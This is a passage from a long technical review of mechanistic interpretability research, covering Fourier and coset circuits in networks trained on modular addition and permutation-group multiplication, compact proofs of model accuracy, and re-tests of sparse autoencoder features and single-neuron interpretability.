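Nanda and colleagues followed their five frequencies through training. The network memorized its examples in the first 1,400 passes. The circuit for the general solution then formed gradually until about pass 9,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. In the last phase, weight decay removed the memorized solution. The sudden improvement on unseen pairs therefore came after most of the circuit had formed.

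He et al. explain where the frequencies come from. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all of them. A frequency grows faster if it starts out larger and if its output angle is already close to twice its input angle, and the one with the best start eventually dominates the neuron. They proved this for neurons that square their input and have small initial weights. This would explain why Nanda et al. found different frequencies in each run, and why those differences are not evidence about the algorithm.

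Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found signs of the algorithm even in networks that never generalized. Swaroop trained MLPs to add modulo 97 with up to 30 per cent of the training answers corrupted. At 30 per cent, the networks got only 0.40 per cent of unseen pairs right. Swaroop then replaced each neuron's weights with ideal waves matching its main frequency and angles, and accuracy rose to 95.8 per cent. A control with random weights ruled out the procedure itself as the source of the improvement.

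The noisy networks had evidently learned useful frequencies and angles, but this doesn't show that they had learned the whole algorithm. The procedure also made every wave clean and gave all neurons equal strength, and the untouched networks had neither property. The study also found that the input weights in these MLPs were close to square waves, which jump between two values, rather than the sine waves usually described. In hand-built networks with ReLU neurons, square input waves also gave slightly higher accuracy than sine waves. A square wave is positive on the same numbers as the matching sine wave, so this result fits approximate cosets better than exact trigonometry.

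### Multiplication and the wrong Fourier basis

Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime, and for a time they seemed to do this quite differently from addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that a multiplying transformer uses all frequencies about equally, but did not attempt to state the full algorithm.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that this result depends on the order in which the numbers are listed. Every number from 1 to 12 is a power of 2 modulo 13. For example, 3 is 2⁴ and 5 is 2⁹. To multiply 3 by 5, one can add the exponents to get 2¹³. The powers repeat every 12 steps, so 2¹³ equals 2¹, which is 2, and 15 is indeed 2 modulo 13. The exponent is called the discrete logarithm, and it turns multiplication into modular addition. A wave that is regular in the exponents looks like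 noise when the numbers are in their usual order, and noise contains all frequencies.

Nguyen trained the same architecture that Nanda and colleagues had used, this time to multiply modulo 113, and analysed it in both orders:

| | Usual order | Order of exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the embedding's frequencies (Gini coefficient, 0 = evenly spread) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
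| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The pattern recurred for ten primes. The paper calls it "universal", but for 113 it appeared in only about 80 per cent of random starts. Three of the four key frequencies in the main network (2, 8 and 56) divide 112, the number of exponents. That would be expected if networks prefer exact cosets, as McCracken and colleagues propose, although a single network is little evidence.

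This finding replaces the earlier account, in which multiplication needs every frequency. The earlier measurement was correct, but it reflected a mismatch between the analysis and the task. However, Nguyen reports spectra and activity patterns but no ablations, and did not apply Zhong and colleagues' two tests. There is strong evidence that the network adds exponents using a few frequencies, but weaker evidence that it does so with the clock algorithm rather than the pizza algorithm, though the architecture makes the clock likely.

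### When two algorithms count as the same

Whether clocks and pizzas are one algorithm depends on what the description has to predict. The difference matters for predicting which sums will fail once most of the circles are gone, because a pizza fails on nearly opposite numbers and a clock does not. It also matters for finding the step that combines the two inputs, which a clock performs at least partly in its attention heads and a pizza in its MLP layer. McCracken and colleagues' scheme doesn't address either point, but it predicts roughly how many frequencies a network needs and covers networks that are neither clocks nor pizzas. They compare it to a standard search procedure that programmers can implement in several ways. Even "pizza" is a fairly abstract label, since Zhong and colleagues define it by the pattern in the logits, not the circuit that produces it.

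The original claim has held for the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in most detail. That network places numbers on circles at five frequencies and scores answers with sums of cosines. The broader claim, that small transformers which generalize on this task use the clock algorithm, now covers only networks with enough attention for their width, and even many of those have non-circular embeddings. The approximate remainder scheme has held in the networks tested so far, but it is a more general description, so it does not replace the other two.

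None of these results shows how large language models add. Queloz and Beckmann argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) that such models generally produce their outputs through several parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others. If so, a single formula is unlikely to describe their arithmetic.

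## Group multiplication: two rival explanations and a third that joined them

Modular addition belongs to a large family of tasks that involve combining two elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into another element of the set. The result of a longer combination must not depend on how it is bracketed, one element must leave all the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects also form a group, called S5. Combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

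Two teams trained the same kind of small network to combine permutations in S5 and published different explanations of the algorithm it learned. A third team then found a structure that both had overlooked. Lan and colleagues use the dispute between the first two teams to argue for auditing.

The network receives two permutations, x and y, and must output xy, the permutation that applies y first and then x. It has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons. Each neuron adds a number that depends only on x to a number that depends only on y, and fires only if the sum is positive. The output weights turn the neurons' activity into a score for each of the 120 possible answers z.

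### Multiplying matrices

A representation gives every element of a group a matrix, in such a way that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices:

ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy)

The obvious representation of S5 uses 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle five coordinates. All of them keep the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, and removing that direction leaves the four-dimensional standard representation. It is irreducible, meaning it does not split into smaller representations. S5 has seven irreducible representations. The simplest, apart from the one that assigns 1 to every permutation, is the sign representation, which assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

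Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network looks up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them in the hidden layer, and scores each answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z)⁻¹. In the standard representation, this trace is the number of places on which xy and z agree, minus 1, so the right answer scores 4 and no other answer scores above 2. The clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

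In the one network the team examined closely, the scores correlated with the traces of only two representations, the standard (0.767) and the sign (0.509), which together explained 84.8 per cent of the variance. The input weights consisted almost entirely of entries from the matrices of these two representations. Of the 128 neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation, 7 to the sign, and 2 never fired. When the team removed the part of the neurons' activity that corresponded to the standard representation's matrix for the product xy, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, well above the 4.79 expected from giving every answer equal probability. Removing the parts that depended on x or y alone did not change the loss.

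The explanation was weakest on the multiplication step. The product matrix accounted for only 11.3 per cent of the variance in the standard neurons' activity, while the matrices of the two inputs accounted for 76.7 per cent. The team could recover the product matrix almost exactly from the hidden layer by a change of coordinates, so the layer does contain that information. How ReLU neurons would multiply two 4 × 4 matrices remained largely unexplained.

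### Sorting permutations into cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the setup and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation uses subgroups, which are smaller groups within a group. For example, the 24 permutations in S5 that don't move the object in place 5 form a subgroup. Combining each of them with the same further permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that move the object from place 5 to place 1. The cosets of a subgroup divide the whole group into non-overlapping sets of equal size.

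One neuron in their account tests whether xy moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Since y acts first, it sends that object to some intermediate place. The object ends up in place 1 only if x then takes an object from that same place to place 1. The neuron therefore gives the five possible places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It adds the value for the place that x draws from and subtracts the value for the place that y sends to:

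| y sends the object from 5 to | x fills place 1 from | Sum | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | −2 − 2 = −4 | 0 |

If the neuron fires, xy does not move the object from 5 to 1. If the neuron is silent, the sum may be zero or negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to tell these cases apart. There are 25 pairs of starting place and destination, and knowing which ones do not occur in xy is enough to identify xy.

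Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the group of 720 permutations of six objects. For each neuron and each subgroup, they compared how much the neuron's input varied within cosets with how much it varied overall. Almost every neuron was nearly constant on each coset of some subgroup. When they removed the neurons that failed even a lenient version of this test, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 S5 networks and fell by one or two percentage points in the other two.

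Stander and colleagues also explained why the earlier evidence had looked convincing. In the coset account, an answer z scores well if it shares many cosets with xy. For the cosets just described, the number shared is the number of places where xy and z agree, which is the trace from the matrix account plus 1. The two algorithms therefore predict the same pattern of scores, so correlating scores with traces cannot distinguish them. Stander and colleagues could not reproduce the evidence for matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, where matrix multiplication only means multiplying 1 and −1.

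### Vectors that the group permutes

In the third study, *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues asked which combinations of matrix entries the neurons use. (This is not the Wu who replied to Makelov and colleagues.) Their answer involves a small set of vectors that the group's matrices only rearrange among themselves. In the standard representation there are five, u₁ to u₅, spaced evenly in four dimensions. If a permutation moves the object in place 2 to place 4, its matrix turns u₂ into u₄. With four objects instead of five, the vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron.

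For each pair of vectors u_i and u_j there is a neuron, or a few that act together, with these weights up to scale:

- weight for x: u_i · ρ(x)a
- weight for y: −a · ρ(y)u_j
- weight to answer z: −u_i · ρ(z)u_j

All neurons in the set share the direction *a*. Because ρ(y) only permutes the vectors, a · ρ(y)u_j can take only five values, one for each place to which y can send the object in place j. The weight for x likewise depends only on the place from which x moves an object to place i. Stander and colleagues' neuron is the case i = 1 and j = 5, where the dot products of *a* with the five vectors are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

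If the five vectors have length 1, each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −¼ with any other. The output weights therefore make an active neuron subtract its full activity from the score of every answer that moves an object from j to i, and add a quarter of it to all the other scores. Five of the 25 neurons could lower the right answer's score, but all five are inactive because their inputs cancel. With the values above, the activity of the 25 neurons always adds up to 40, so the right answer scores 10. Every wrong answer has at least one active neuron lowering its score, and the best wrong answer scores 7.5. The right answer therefore leads by 2.5 for all 14,400 pairs of inputs.

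Both earlier findings follow from this. Each weight is a combination of entries from one irreducible representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse: a neuron weight with both properties must be a projection of such a set of vectors. Neither property is enough alone, because a trace is made of matrix entries but need not be constant on cosets, and a function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several representations. For a single weight, the new account is logically equivalent to the two old ones combined. It adds the relations between weights and between neurons: the shared direction, the full set of pairs, and output weights that match the inputs.

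### Why networks prefer some representations

Chughtai and colleagues had trained 50 networks on S5 and could not explain which representations the networks learned. The sign and the standard representation were the most common. Another four-dimensional representation, which multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign, was rarer, even though it performs better for the same total size of weights. In the new account, this rarer representation needs more neurons than the standard one. The group permutes a set of five vectors in the standard representation, but multiplying by the sign turns some vectors into their negatives, so the smallest such set has ten. With one neuron for every pair of vectors, the standard representation needs 25 neurons and the rarer one needs 100.

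| Representation | Smallest set of vectors | Neurons for all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (4 dimensions) | 5 | 25 |
| First 5-dimensional | 6 | 36 |
| Standard times sign (4 dimensions) | 10 | 100 |
| Second 5-dimensional | 12 | 144 |
| 6-dimensional | 20 | 400 |

None of the 50 networks learned the six-dimensional representation, which would need over three times as many neurons as each network has. Wu and colleagues report that the order of set sizes matches the order of learning frequencies. The match is looser than that suggests, because Chughtai and colleagues describe the three representations in the middle of the table as about equally common, though they need very different numbers of neurons. Some networks also learned the representation that needs 144 neurons, presumably in an incomplete form. The number of neurons needed explains the preference for the standard representation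 well, but probably not the whole pattern. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), which studies longer chains of group elements, finds that networks acquire representations in order of their importance to the task.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Since all three accounts fit much of the same evidence, Wu and colleagues needed a stricter comparison. They used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which applied it to small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. Jason Gross led that project and also advised Wu's team, so this was not an independent test of the method.

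The method turns an explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network. Anyone can get the exact accuracy by trying every input, but a good explanation should make most of that work unnecessary. The program has four steps:

1. Build an idealized network whose weights follow the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate a minimum for the idealized network's margin, the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one.
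3. Calculate a maximum for how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones in the wrong answer's favour.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the difference. The real network must get all of these right.

Suppose the idealized margin is 2.5. If the real scores can reduce that margin by at most 2.0, the right answer must still score highest. If they could reduce it by 3.0, the program can't count the input as correct, even if the network answers it correctly. A false explanation therefore can't produce a false guarantee, only a low bound, because its idealized network is far from the real one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity, because an accurate explanation gives a tight bound and a simple one gives a short proof.

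The program's speed depends on the structure that the explanation identifies. Trying every pair of inputs takes time proportional to m|G|³, for m neurons and |G| group elements. In the new account, the idealized margin is the same for every pair, so the program can find it by computing it for one pair. The slowest remaining step takes time proportional to m|G|².

Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks trained on S5:

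| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | Not reported |
| Permuted vectors, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Permuted vectors, the 55% of networks that fit | 91.7% | Not reported separately |

The guarantee averaged 50.4 per cent, but it was close to 100 per cent for about half of the networks and 0 for most of the others. The team found that in many of the failures, either the direction *a* varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The figure of 91.7 per cent excludes networks with either fault. Both faults are visible in the weights, but the researchers identified them by studying networks on which the method had failed, so 50.4 per cent is the fairer measure of how much the account explains.

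In every network that fit the explanation, replacing all the trained weights with idealized ones lowered the loss. This further supports the explanation, since the parts it leaves out were not helping.

The times cover only the check and exclude the search for the vectors, so the threefold gain in speed does not apply to the whole analysis. Wu and colleagues ran the search several times per network and kept the result with the best bound, which is legitimate because every bound is valid. Saving 1.45 seconds on a network this small has little practical value, but the time matters as a measure of how much the explanation compresses the network.

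### What a bound of zero means

A guarantee of 0 per cent is true of any network, which is why the researchers call it vacuous. It does not show that the coset account is wrong. In that account, a neuron's input is near zero when xy lies in a certain coset, but many sets of weights satisfy this condition, including some that would make the network fail. For instance, if other cosets also gave sums near zero, the neuron would hardly ever fire. The account also specifies little about the output weights and nothing about the bias, a constant that the network adds to each answer's score. The program had to use the worst case for everything the account left unspecified. Wu and colleagues trained networks without a bias to remove one of these gaps, but the bound was still 0.

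They accept that some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. Translating a verbal explanation into a program requires judgement, and a more sympathetic translation might have done better. They did not score the matrix account separately. It does not explain what the ReLU neurons do, so it offers no obvious way to avoid calculating their output for every input.

### The same interventions where cosets are impossible

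Stander and colleagues argued that the evidence for a circuit is only correlational until researchers break the circuit in targeted ways and see the predicted result. They ran a series of such interventions on their 128 networks, and the results all matched the coset account's predictions.

Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the whole group and {0}. Neither divides the elements into cosets that a network could use, so the coset account must be false for these networks.

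| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the weights for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

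The effects differ in size, partly because the addition networks trained for less time, but each intervention had the same kind of effect on both tasks. The most informative intervention replaced ReLU with the absolute value. This lowered the loss on S5, which Stander and colleagues presented as a strange property that the matrix account does not predict, but it also lowered the loss on addition. ReLU(t) = (t + |t|)/2, and in the permuted-vector circuit the contributions from t cancel when summed over all neurons. Only the |t|/2 term remains, so switching to |t| roughly doubles the useful signal. Any network with that cancellation will respond in the same way, whether or not it uses cosets.

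The interventions could have refuted the coset account. If reversing both signs had ruined accuracy, for example, the proposed cancellation could not have been the mechanism. But the results were only weak evidence for the account, because other algorithms would produce the same results. McCracken and colleagues had argued that networks for modular addition use approximate cosets, so the two kinds of network may respond alike because they work alike. In that case, the interventions support the broader scheme and not the exact subgroups in the original claim. The direct measurements of neurons are better evidence for exact subgroups, and Wu and colleagues found coset structure in all the networks they examined.

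### The networks that remain unexplained

The permuted-vector account covers only about half of the S5 networks, 52 per cent of those trained on permutations of four objects, and 22 per cent of those trained on the even permutations of five. In the latter two cases, the main fault was missing pairs of vectors, which Wu and colleagues saw more often when the sets of vectors were large relative to the group. They suspect that these networks approximate the full sum over pairs, much as a few neurons approximate an integral in modular addition. Attempts to guarantee low loss, rather than high accuracy, gave no useful bounds even for the networks that fit the account.

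Later theory supports part of the account. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, under idealized training, each neuron almost always settles on a single irreducible representation (or that representation and its complex conjugate), and that its three sets of weights take the simple, mutually aligned form that Wu and colleagues had measured. The proof holds for every finite group, but only covers neurons that square their input, not ReLU neurons. The result also does not require the vectors to come from a small set that the group permutes, so it does not explain the cosets. McCracken, Wei and colleagues found exact and approximate cosets in networks that combine the rotations and reflections of a polygon, as reported in *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*,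 which suggests that cosets are not unique to permutations.

Chughtai and colleagues' claim that these networks use irreducible representations has held up, as has Stander and colleagues' claim that individual neurons are constant on cosets. The permuted-vector circuit has replaced both accounts as the description of the complete algorithm in the networks it fits. The algorithm in the other networks is undecided. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) still uses the matrix account as its starting point for multiplication tables in which some elements have no inverse.

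## Features: single neurons and sparse autoencoders re-tested

Researchers can read, almost weight by weight, a network that multiplies permutations. In a larger network, they first have to choose which units to read. After 2020, much of the field gave up on the obvious choice, the single neuron, because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers turned instead to features, which are directions in a network's activity, and trained extra networks to find them. They have since re-tested both the features and the evidence against neurons.

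### The neuron for cat faces and cars

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described the parts of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. The team also published a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons that respond to dogs.

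They explained this by superposition. On this hypothesis, a network that needs more concepts than it has neurons gives each concept a direction running across several neurons, and lets unrelated concepts share neurons as long as they do not interfere. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart:

concept 1 = (1, 0), concept 2 = (−0.5, 0.87), concept 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

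A later layer can check for each concept by taking the dot product of the activity with that concept's direction and ignoring negative results. If only concept 1 is present, the results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present, the results are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the layer still identifies the right concepts. If all three are present, the activity cancels to zero, so the scheme works only when few concepts are active at once. The first neuron's activity changes with all three concepts, so studying it alone would be confusing.

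This became a standard argument for studying units other than single neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, used the cat-and-car neuron as an example.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The proposed remedy was the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a few active features out of many. An encoder turns the activity vector x into a long list of numbers z_j, most of them zero. A decoder then rebuilds x from them:

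x̂ = Σ z_j d_j + b

Each d_j is a feature's direction, and b is a constant. In the classic version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

The first term penalizes errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. The list of features is usually much longer than x. For example, the 2,304 numbers from a layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, might become 73,728 features.

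Nobody can label that many features by hand, so a language model reads passages on which a feature fires and writes a description. The description scores well if a language model can use it to predict where else the feature fires. Researchers also steer the model, raising or lowering z_j to see how the output changes. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and reported that they were generally interpretable and could be used to steer the model.

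These claims are weaker than the claim that the model itself computes with the features. Many different lists of directions can reconstruct the same activity, so a good reconstruction does not show that the autoencoder has found the right one.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether the usual scores depend on the model having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

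- the trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random ones of the same average size and spread
- the same, but with the trained token vectors left in place
- a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that no word had a consistent input

They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of passages were the right ones. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model overlapped with those for the three randomized versions, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained versions more clearly outscored the randomized ones.

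A random network can have describable features because text is already sparse, in that any given word is absent from most positions. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zeros and the columns of D are directions, a random layer W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z

The list z stays the same and only the directions change, so an autoencoder can still find z. Real layers are not purely linear, but in toy experiments random MLP layers also seemed to preserve this sparsity or even increase it. Heap and colleagues did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

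Defenders of sparse autoencoders replied that part of this was already known. Anthropic had previously trained an autoencoder on a one-layer transformer with random weights. Many of its features fired on single tokens, such as "span" and "file", and others fired on arbitrary-looking parts of broad contexts such as computer code. Single-token features are the easiest to score well on, because the description "fires on the word 'span'" predicts such a feature's activity almost perfectly. The defenders also pointed to features in trained models, such as one for position in the text, that they would not expect in a random network.

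Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

where p_t is the share of the activity that falls on token t. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit.) A feature that fires on one token scores 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens scores 3. In the trained models this measure rose from layer to layer, but in the randomized ones it tended to stay lower. The average description score had hidden a real difference. Heap and colleagues explicitly do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, only that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation.

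The result may also be specific to language. Adam Karvonen and colleagues had found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare the way most words are.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the model. They began with artificial data so that they would know the true features. Each vector had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. They gave each of four popular autoencoder designs exactly 3,200 features and the correct level of sparsity.

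When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the data but found almost none of the 3,200 true features. One of them found only 3. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, found 99.9 per cent. The team then made some features much more common than others, as in real models. All four designs now explained 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK's results show that the method can work, but nobody could have identified the better design from explained variance in the second test.

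The team also trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with part of each autoencoder held at its random starting values. In one version the directions d_j could not change, and in another the encoder could not. In a third, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. They report these scores:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
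|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Description score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The result in the last row resembles Makelov and colleagues' experiment, in which a search for a direction succeeded even in an MLP layer with random weights. If a partly random autoencoder edits facts as well as a trained one, successful editing is not evidence that the trained autoencoder found the model's own features.

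However, the partly random versions are less random than they sound. In the first two, the other half of the autoencoder still learns. In the third, a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach 0.6 with another direction at right angles to that starting value. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 can reflect a lot of learning. The experiment therefore shows that the scores barely differ between partial and full training, but not that the fully trained features are meaningless.

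### Training runs and simple classifiers

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, a 2025 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, reports that separate training runs produce different lists of features. This would not happen if a model had one true list and autoencoders found it. Two different lists could both be correct if each covered part of a much longer one, in which case runs should agree on common features and differ on rare ones. But the results of Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data suggest a less favourable explanation. An autoencoder can reconstruct activity well with almost no correct features, so different runs could produce different wrong lists.

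Researchers also compare features with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to detect one concept in a model's activity. If a feature really is the model's own concept, it should detect that concept about as well as a probe does and keep working on new kinds of text. Korznikov and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Heindrich and colleagues, in which features generalized poorly across tasks. They cite two others in which autoencoders did worse than expected in practical applications. A feature can perform worse than a probe and still be real, because the probe is trained on labelled examples of that exact concept. But if it does perform worse, there is one less practical reason to train an autoencoder when labels are available.

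### Coffee, coffins and a cup of poison

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's 2024 results on Claude 3 Sonnet. They had no access to that model, so they used Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of autoencoders, one for each of its 32 layers, with 32,768 features each. A language model had written the features' labels.

The team reproduced the basic results. A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on words such as "coffee" and "espresso", including in German and Japanese translations. It fired more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee. When the team amplified it, the model's answer to "My favorite drink is" changed from a margarita to coffee. Features for regret, for phrases like "would have" and for lists also behaved as labelled.

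Others did not:

| Label | What the feature did |
|---|---|
| References to coffee (layer 29) | Fired on the token "coff", including in "coffin" |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | Fired on "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Fired after "cup of" or "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | Fired on "exposure" in photography too |
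| Discussions of climate change | Fired on 96.7 per cent of all tokens |

Steering was erratic as well. Amplifying a tennis feature by a factor of 1 changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and it took a factor of 2 to produce tennis. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at a factor of 5 and hot tea at 6, and began to damage the grammar at 8. When asked for an example of a bird, the model steered with a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" named the American robin, not a pigeon, at all three strengths.

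Layer 18 alone had five features with labels about coffee. The team wrote ten words or phrases to fit each label and found that the labels poorly predicted which feature would respond most. In their figures, the intended feature responded most strongly for two of the five lists, compared with one expected by chance.

Ronge and colleagues chose examples and did not estimate how common such failures are. They argue that even a few easily found failures matter if anyone wants to rely on steering for safety. They show only one continuation for each setting, so some of the odd steps, such as the one from baseball to soccer, may be accidents of sampling. Their results do not contradict everything Anthropic has written, since its researchers had described automatic labels as hypotheses and said that some features are not cleanly interpretable.

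The coffin case is mainly a failure of labelling. When the team suppressed the feature and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature therefore fires on "coff" and also affects whether the model writes it, so its behaviour is consistent. Ronge and colleagues still count this against the method, because the aim was to extract human concepts rather than strings of letters. They recommend judging features by their effect on the output more than by the text that makes them fire. They note that in Anthropic's own 2024 data, how strongly a feature fired poorly predicted how much the output changed when the feature was removed.

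Re-tests on open models support the claim that autoencoders can extract recognizable features, some of which can be used to steer a model. The re-tests support only a narrower version of the claim that a feature's label describes what it does. It is undecided whether models compute with these features.

### The vision network read again

In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the original vision evidence, withdrew his interpretation of it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that he and Olah misread the circuit connecting cars to dogs. They had thought the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads the combination. He sees the connections as ordinary generalization. He also says he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published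 example. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron also has a simpler explanation: it responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars.

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, also retrained InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easily interpretable. When he retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, he judged 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If the superposition account is right, neurons in smaller networks should mix unrelated concepts more. Instead, they covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, and larger networks had separate neurons for more specific ones.

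The legible neurons in a network retrained with a different architecture do not show what the original network's neurons were doing. To address this, Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and followed its least legible neurons. As they developed, these neurons spread into neighbouring concepts rather than arbitrary ones, which he calls recursive generalization. In a language model, for example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well think its triggers were unrelated.

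For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activity, positive or negative, so a neuron with a different job for each sign can still count as two clean poles. In 2023 Anthropic rated the median neuron of a small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Those studies used different models, tools and measures, so the contrast doesn't show how much neurons themselves have changed. Cammarata warns that his percentages depend on how weak an activation he counts and on what he regards as a single thing.

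Other researchers were unconvinced by the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall prospects for interpretability. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

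### Testing neurons in a language model

Goodfire's more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November and examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Curt Tigges had also led the study that tracked the name circuit through training. The Qwen model's MLP layers are divided into groups of neurons called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

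The team tested three ways neurons might be unusable as units of analysis. One was that single neurons might have no identifiable role because only large combinations matter. When they ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of expert neuron activations at each step, the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent.

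The team also checked whether neurons had too many roles to list. For each neuron, they traced which earlier components drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped its firings by function. Most neurons had either one group or one that dominated the neuron's effects. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second use for tornadoes. The team acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

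Lastly, neurons might have resisted description. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron after running experiments on it, and the team tested these descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
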